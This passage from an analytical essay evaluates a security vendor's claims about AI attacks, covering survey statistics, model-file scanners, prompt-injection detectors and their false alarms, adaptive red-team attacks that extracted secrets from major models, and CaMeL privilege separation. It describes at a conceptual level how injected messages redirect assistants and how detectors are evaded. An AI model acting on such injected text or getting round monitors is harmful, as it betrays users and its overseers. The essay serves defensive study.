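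David C's article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms that was first described in the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. Much like Harkins, David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put generative AI into most of their applications. But language models lack the separation between commands and data that solved the problem for databases, so David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

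He recommends designing the system on the assumption that someone will eventually trick the model. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger couldn't use. David C suggests that a company that can't accept the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. The rule about privileges is access control, one of the oldest ideas in security, so the NCSC's advice supports Brockway at least as much as Harkins.

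### Attacks that nobody notices

Many security leaders have told Harkins that they give attacks on AI low priority because they rarely see any. In ReversingLabs' article, he replied, "The absence of evidence doesn't prove the evidence of absence," and asked how he would learn of an attack without monitoring built for AI models.

The answer depends on how good the monitoring is. Let p be the chance, before looking at any evidence, that someone attacked a company's models this year, and let d be the chance that the company would notice. If it notices nothing, and there are no false alarms to worry about, the remaining chance of an attack is

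p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p, the chance that a company was attacked, starts at 0.5. A year with no detected attacks lowers it to 9 percent if monitoring catches 90 percent of attacks, but only to 49 percent if monitoring catches 5 percent. So Harkins is right that a company with poor monitoring learns almost nothing from a quiet year.

A lack of detected attacks is never evidence that an attack happened. If a company had good reason to put the chance of an attack that year at 5 percent, and its poor monitoring detected nothing, the chance that one happened is still just under 5 percent. Harkins needs another reason to think attacks are common.

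Silence across a whole industry is more informative. Suppose attackers hit 100 companies, each has a 5 percent chance of noticing, and 55 percent of those that notice tell the public. If the companies notice and report attacks independently, there is only about a 6 percent chance that the public hears of no attacks. Companies with the same blind spot could all miss the same attack, so the true chance of silence may be higher.

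Victims would also notice some attacks without special monitoring. Harkins imagines criminals disabling a hospital's imaging models and demanding a ransom, but the ransom demand would alert the hospital to the attack. His argument is stronger for model theft, because the owner still has the model and may never notice that it was copied.

### Surveys of AI incidents

As evidence that attacks are common, Harkins cited a HiddenLayer survey of 250 people in senior IT and data science roles when he spoke to ReversingLabs in March 2025. He said that 76 percent had experienced an AI security incident or breach, that 45 percent of those incidents came from malware in models downloaded from public repositories, and that 45 percent of organizations had kept an incident quiet for fear of a public backlash.

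In its release for the survey, HiddenLayer (2024) instead reported that 74 percent of organizations "definitely" knew of an AI breach in 2024. (The release is dated March 2024, evidently a slip for 2025.) The 76 percent was the share with an internal debate about which team should control AI security, so Harkins seems to have mixed up the two numbers. The two-point difference hardly matters, but "breach" and "some level of" incident could mean quite different things, and the release defines neither.

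The 45 percent for malware is less clear. Harkins first applied it to incidents, then in the same interview to "people" who had found malware in downloaded models. The figure in the release could be a share of everyone surveyed or of only the organizations that knew of a breach, in which case it comes to about a third of everyone surveyed. The 45 percent for nondisclosure matches the release, although Harkins acknowledged that some of those companies may have had no duty to disclose.

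The trend is also doubtful. HiddenLayer presented the 74 percent as a rise from 67 percent the year before. But when it announced the previous year's survey of 150 people, it reported that 77 percent of companies had "identified breaches to their AI in the past year" (HiddenLayer, 2024), which would make 74 percent a fall. The 77 percent may have included people who were less than certain, but the releases don't explain the difference.

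For the 2026 edition, HiddenLayer (2026) again surveyed 250 leaders and found that 31 percent did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past 12 months. At most 69 percent therefore knew of one, down from 74 percent the year before. Malware in public repositories was still the most cited source of breaches, at 35 percent, but the category now included code as well as models. The share that admitted withholding a report rose to 53 percent. The web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to research from more than 500 professionals, compared with the 250 leaders in the release.

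These surveys are hard to reconcile with Harkins' fourth premise, that companies can't see attacks on their models, because about three quarters of the companies definitely knew of one. They could be noticing some attacks and missing many more. But in the 2025 survey, 74 percent knew of a breach and only 32 percent had deployed a technology to deal with the threats, so at least 42 percent knew of a breach without having such a technology. Either ordinary tools and alert employees find many AI incidents, or the respondents used "breach" loosely. The 74 percent figure also doesn't fit well with what Harkins hears from many security leaders, who tell him that they rarely see attacks.

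Surveys from outside HiddenLayer give much lower numbers. IBM (2025) found that 13 percent of the organizations it studied had suffered a breach of AI models or applications, and its figure rose to more than 20 percent in 2026. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* notes that supply chain compromises were the most common cause of these breaches in 2025. This fits Harkins' concern about downloaded models, though a supply chain compromise can also involve a plug-in. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 32 percent had experienced a prompt-based attack on an AI application in the previous 12 months. Gartner's figure may include attacks that failed.

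Counts of software flaws can't settle the matter. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 2,130 AI software vulnerabilities published in 2025, 4.42 percent of all published that year, but a published vulnerability may never be used in an attack.

Some of the gap between 13 and 74 percent may be due to differences between the surveys' respondents. Pearcy (2025), in another HiddenLayer post, describes the company's respondents as IT leaders responsible for securing or developing AI, so their employers probably use more AI than most. But IBM's 2026 sample included only organizations that had already suffered a breach, which should raise its figure. IBM also sells security services, and its venture arm has invested in HiddenLayer, so it has little commercial reason to understate the problem.

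## The defenses Harkins advocates and how well they work

Harkins recommends scanning model files before use, monitoring models while they run, and testing them with simulated attacks, and HiddenLayer sells products for all three. He also wants developers to sign their models and companies to keep a list of the models they use. Most of these defenses adapt what security teams already do for ordinary software.

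### Scanning model files

A model scanner, the counterpart of an antivirus scanner, reads a model file before anyone loads it. For a pickle file, it reads the stored instructions without running them and lists the functions they would call. It compares these with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both, and then labels the file, for example as "safe" or "unsafe".

Legitimate models sometimes need the same functions that attackers use, so a strict scanner flags many harmless files and a lenient one misses malicious files.

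Harkins told ReversingLabs that companies' existing scanners "don't work for that", but free scanners made for models already exist, and Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, measured how many malicious models four such scanners would catch. They checked 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in spring 2026, using their own tool, which runs each model and records what it does to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One, which would have given an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it. ModelScan caught 29 percent of the 41, PickleScan 56 percent, Fickling 80 percent and ModelAudit 93 percent.

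In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three of these scanners on 706 harmless models. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25.1 percent. Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file it could read. ModelScan had the fewest false alarms, at about 4 percent, but it couldn't read about 30 percent of the files and had also caught the fewest malicious models.

Both sets of figures need some caution. Ali and Case counted only malicious models that their own tool found, which misses code that doesn't run during the test. The 706 harmless models were mostly files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, plus 21 it had labeled unsafe, so they may be harder to judge than most. Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark with 0.7 percent false alarms. This suggests that scanners can improve a lot, although the same team built the scanner and the benchmark.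 Neither study included HiddenLayer's scanner in its comparison.

A "safe" label also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. In tests for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face labeled two malicious files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the files' format. A scanner that looks for dangerous code also won't find a backdoor that poisoned training data left in the weights.

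Malicious models seem to be rare. The 41 in Ali and Case's scan come to about 1 in 3,500 uploads. A company that picked 100 of those uploads at random would have about a 3 percent chance of getting at least one malicious model, and well-known models are probably safer than random ones. This makes it harder to believe that malware in downloaded models is as common as HiddenLayer's surveys suggest. In comments that Harkins signed, HiddenLayer (2024) told NIST, the US standards agency, that it had found "thousands of models" in public repositories with poisoned data, backdoors or malicious code, but gave no breakdown. Scanning is still worthwhile because it is quick. Even Ali and Case's relatively slow method took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

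### Runtime detection

Runtime detection, modeled on EDR, checks a model's inputs and outputs while it is in use. For a fraud detector, it might look for one account sending thousands of slightly different payments, which could mean somebody is copying the model or searching for an adversarial input. For a language model, a second, smaller model often scores each prompt or document on how closely it resembles a prompt injection. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system blocks the text or alerts somebody. HiddenLayer's comments to NIST also mention isolating, profiling and misleading the attacker.

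Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even a small false alarm rate can cause trouble. Suppose a service receives 1 million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks. Its detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts:

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The company gets about 10,100 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real. Checking them at two minutes each takes about 336 hours. If the system blocks flagged prompts automatically, it refuses almost 10,000 legitimate requests a day. Raising detection from 95 to 99 percent adds only four true alerts, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent leaves about 195 alerts, roughly half of them real.

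Many detectors do much worse than the one in this example. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the text that AI agents receive from tools such as calendars and bank accounts. Their false alarm rates at default settings ranged from zero to over 90 percent. One detector, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence.

Liu also set each detector's threshold to give 1 percent false alarms on each benchmark. PIGuard then caught 95.1 percent of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1 percent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from the first benchmark. The best detector on AgentDojo caught 82.2 percent, and its developers had trained it on text similar to what agents receive. Buyers therefore learn little from a vendor's benchmark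 score and should test detectors on their own data.

Detectors also mistake harmless text about security for attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained specifically to detect injections wrongly flagged 38 and 47 percent of difficult harmless examples. Two general safety classifiers wrongly flagged only 15 and 18 percent but missed far more attacks. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem, because the specialized detectors gave very high scores to about a third of the texts they wrongly flagged.

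These tests used fixed attacks, and Liu notes that an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would do better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two studies of adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight published defenses in one study and more than 90 percent of the time against twelve in the other.

Checking the output can work better when the company knows exactly what must not get out. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But such code can find a known password more easily than it can recognize a misleading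 summary or a wrong medical diagnosis.

Runtime monitoring can help even if it misses the first successful attack. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed attempts to use tools, because attackers will probably need several tries. This advice, like Anthropic's discovery of distillation across many accounts, supports Harkins' point about visibility more than it supports any claim that monitoring can reliably block attacks.

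### Red teaming

Red teaming is the AI counterpart of penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems. In red teaming, testers or an automated tool send a model many hostile inputs and record which ones work. The company can then try to fix these failures before release and repeat the tests after changing the model.

A test in which every attack fails gives only limited assurance. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the company can be 95 percent confident that the success rate for such attacks is below about 0.3 percent. But even at 0.1 percent, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes. Attackers also don't choose at random, and they may use a method that the testers never tried. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* notes that most red-team tests use a fixed list of attacks. Its adaptive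 attacker extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on.

A company may find a weakness that it can't remove. HiddenLayer reported a prompt technique called policy puppetry that worked across major models, and Harkins called it "unpatchable" in *Cyber Means Business* (Goodchild, 2025).

### Model signing and inventories

Harkins supports the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security standards, and told ReversingLabs that he expects it to produce standards for model signing. Model signing would work much like code signing. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. The user's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If the file has changed since signing, the check fails.

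Signing would help against takeovers of abandoned account names, which Unit 42 exploited. Someone who takes over an old name doesn't have the previous owner's key, so software that requires that key would reject the new model. But a signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A developer can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and a criminal can sign a malicious one with their own key.

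An AI bill of materials, the counterpart of the older software bill of materials, lists what went into an AI system, such as its models, their sources and the software they need. Harkins also wants companies to keep an inventory of the AI they use, including AI inside products they buy. He suggests asking lawyers and building managers about AI use too, because a law firm might put a client's documents into a model and an elevator might use one to manage passenger traffic.

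An inventory helps a company respond to attacks, though it doesn't detect them. HiddenLayer's comments to NIST describe a malicious package that stole passwords and access keys from people who installed an experimental version of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, in the last week of 2022. A company with a good inventory could quickly find the affected machines, although an ordinary software bill of materials would have been enough in this case. An AI bill of materials is more useful when the problem lies in a model or its training data. Neither helps with a model that an employee uses without telling anyone.

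### Limiting what a model can do

In the July 2025 interview with Goodchild, Harkins called general-purpose language models "overprovisioned and underprotected". He advised companies to separate a model's influence from its permissions (privilege separation), so that someone who manipulates the model can't do everything the model's user could. For example, an assistant might draft email replies but need a person's approval to send them.

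The interview then gets two names wrong, including MLDR, which it expands as "Model Lifecycle Defense and Response" and describes as a framework for every stage of a model's life. MLDR is HiddenLayer's Machine Learning Detection and Response, a product that monitors inputs and outputs. Seventeen months earlier, Harkins had signed HiddenLayer's comments to NIST, which use the correct name, so an editor may have introduced the mistake.

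The interview also expands CaMeL as "Content and Memory Layering" and describes it as separating what a model knows from what someone asks it to do. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) gives the correct expansion, "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". CaMeL, which comes from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates the part of a system that plans actions from the part that reads untrusted text.

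In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him about a meeting.

1. A privileged language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts an address and sends the notice.
2. A quarantined language model reads the messages and returns an address. It can't use any tools.
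3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software applies the company's rules and allows or refuses the action.

A malicious message can't add a new step, such as forwarding the user's files, because the privileged model never reads the message. It might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The company can block sending to any address taken from an untrusted message, but then the assistant also can't send to that address when it really is Bob's.

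This is why CaMeL can make an assistant less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts it will shrink as models get better at planning. But in reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its rules on blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. The separation also fails if the user tells the assistant to follow whatever instructions are in a file, since the privileged model may then write a program that follows them.

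For agents that use tools, CaMeL has an advantage over attack detectors because it can limit the damage without recognizing the attack. David C also recommends relying on fixed rules outside the language model, and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on this approach. However, CaMeL doesn't stop a malicious email from distorting its own summary, and it offers little to a bank whose fraud detector misjudges a payment.

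Prompt injection becomes possible when someone other than the user wrote part of the data. Harkins misses this point in his example of mixing data with instructions, where he warns against giving a model a customer list and asking it to write an email campaign in the same prompt. If the employee is allowed to use the list, putting it beside the request isn't the main danger.

### Paying for protection and disclosing the risk

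Harkins also uses his rule that material benefit brings material risk to argue that companies should pay for protection out of the AI project's budget and tell investors about serious risks. HiddenLayer's comments to NIST state the rule more cautiously, saying that a material risk "could occur" if someone compromises the technology.

A model's benefit is a poor measure of its risk. The expected loss depends on how likely a successful attack is and how much it would cost. Suppose an online shop's recommendation model brings in $50 million a year. Losing it for three days would cost about $400,000 in sales. A staff chatbot might save only $100,000 a year, but if it can read every customer's records, it needs more protection than the recommendation model because a prompt injection could cost millions.

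Harkins has seen that some losses are worth accepting. In the 1980s he ran credit operations for a chain of department stores and, as he told ReversingLabs, the stores did best with 2 percent bad debt, half of it from fraud. Protecting models can likewise cost more than the losses it prevents. Funding security from the AI budget is still sensible because it makes managers consider the risk when they approve a project, but they shouldn't set security spending by the size of that budget.

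US public companies must already disclose material cybersecurity incidents under rules that the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted in July 2023 (SEC, 2023). They have four business days to do so after deciding that an incident is material, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Disclosure Rules for Cybersecurity Incidents and Governance and Key Takeaways* (2023). Each year, they must also describe how they manage cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and whether the risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to (Davis Polk, *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap*).

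These rules don't require companies to report every attack on a model. In *What SEC Rules Mean for your AI*, published on HiddenLayer's website, Pearcy (2023) claimed that companies must now report "any adversarial attacks on their AI models". Pearcy added that 76 percent of machine learning attacks had a physical-world impact and that companies would have to disclose all the attacks in the data. But a physical effect can be too small to matter to investors. The figure may not even describe attacks, since HiddenLayer's later comments to NIST give 76 percent as the share of AI *incidents* with physical effects, citing a database of harms and near harms from AI.

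The rules were still in force in April 2026, when financial trade groups used SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) to ask the SEC to rescind the requirements for both incident reports and annual descriptions. The groups argue that the incident rule leads to premature disclosure, as the legal website freewritings.law explains, and that companies would still disclose material risks and incidents under older rules, much as Intel did in 2010. There is no sign of a repeal since the letter.

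Harkins would go further than the SEC. He wants something like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that makes executives vouch for their company's financial controls. Executives would have to attest to the state of the security controls for the technology their company makes and uses.

### Shared responsibility and approved tools

Harkins told Goodchild that "it's not responsible if it's not secure". Many companies have frameworks for responsible AI that cover fairness, bias and transparency, but he thinks these mean little if an attacker can change what the model does after release. He is right that a fair lending model doesn't stay fair when someone manipulates it. But a well-protected model can still discriminate, so security can't replace the work these frameworks cover.

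In the 2024 CyberScoop article *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, Harkins and Matt Keating, head of AI security at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, called for governments, AI developers and users to share responsibility for AI security. They compare a model to a building. Governments set the building code, which might require AI bills of materials. Developers build to the code, and companies that use the model add the fire alarms and escape routes. The comparison doesn't settle who pays when a model fails. Booz Allen's venture arm had invested in Harkins's employer, HiddenLayer, so both writers' employers stood to gain from more spending on AI security.

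Some employees use AI without permission, which is often called shadow AI. Harkins told ReversingLabs that bans should be "tactical and temporary", because employees will get around them and the company will no longer see what they are doing. He would rather offer approved tools with logging and limits on sensitive data. For public chatbots, he suggests a warning screen that tells employees not to enter personal information or company secrets. For example, a manager could ask for advice on coaching an abrasive employee without naming the person. Harkins guesses that simple steps like this would remove about 95 percent of the risk, but he gives no evidence for the number.

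### The market in 2026

HiddenLayer's *Reflections on RSAC 2026* (2026) observes that nearly every vendor at that year's RSA Conference presented itself as an AI security provider. Some had added features to older products, while others had mainly changed their marketing. The post also warns that some published vendor lists rely on sponsorship or companies' self-assessments.

HiddenLayer also writes that guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs or enforce rules on them, are "not sufficient on their own". The research on detectors supports that. HiddenLayer then argues that buyers need specialized products and can't rely on extended versions of traditional tools. It has a commercial interest in this claim because it competes with the vendors that sell those extensions. But privilege separation shows that an old security idea can still work well on new systems. In the post, HiddenLayer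 tells buyers to demand evidence but gives no detection or false alarm rates for its own products.

Vendors and researchers are paying more attention to agents, which can send money or delete files. For a company buying protection, an agent's permissions therefore matter at least as much as the detector's score.
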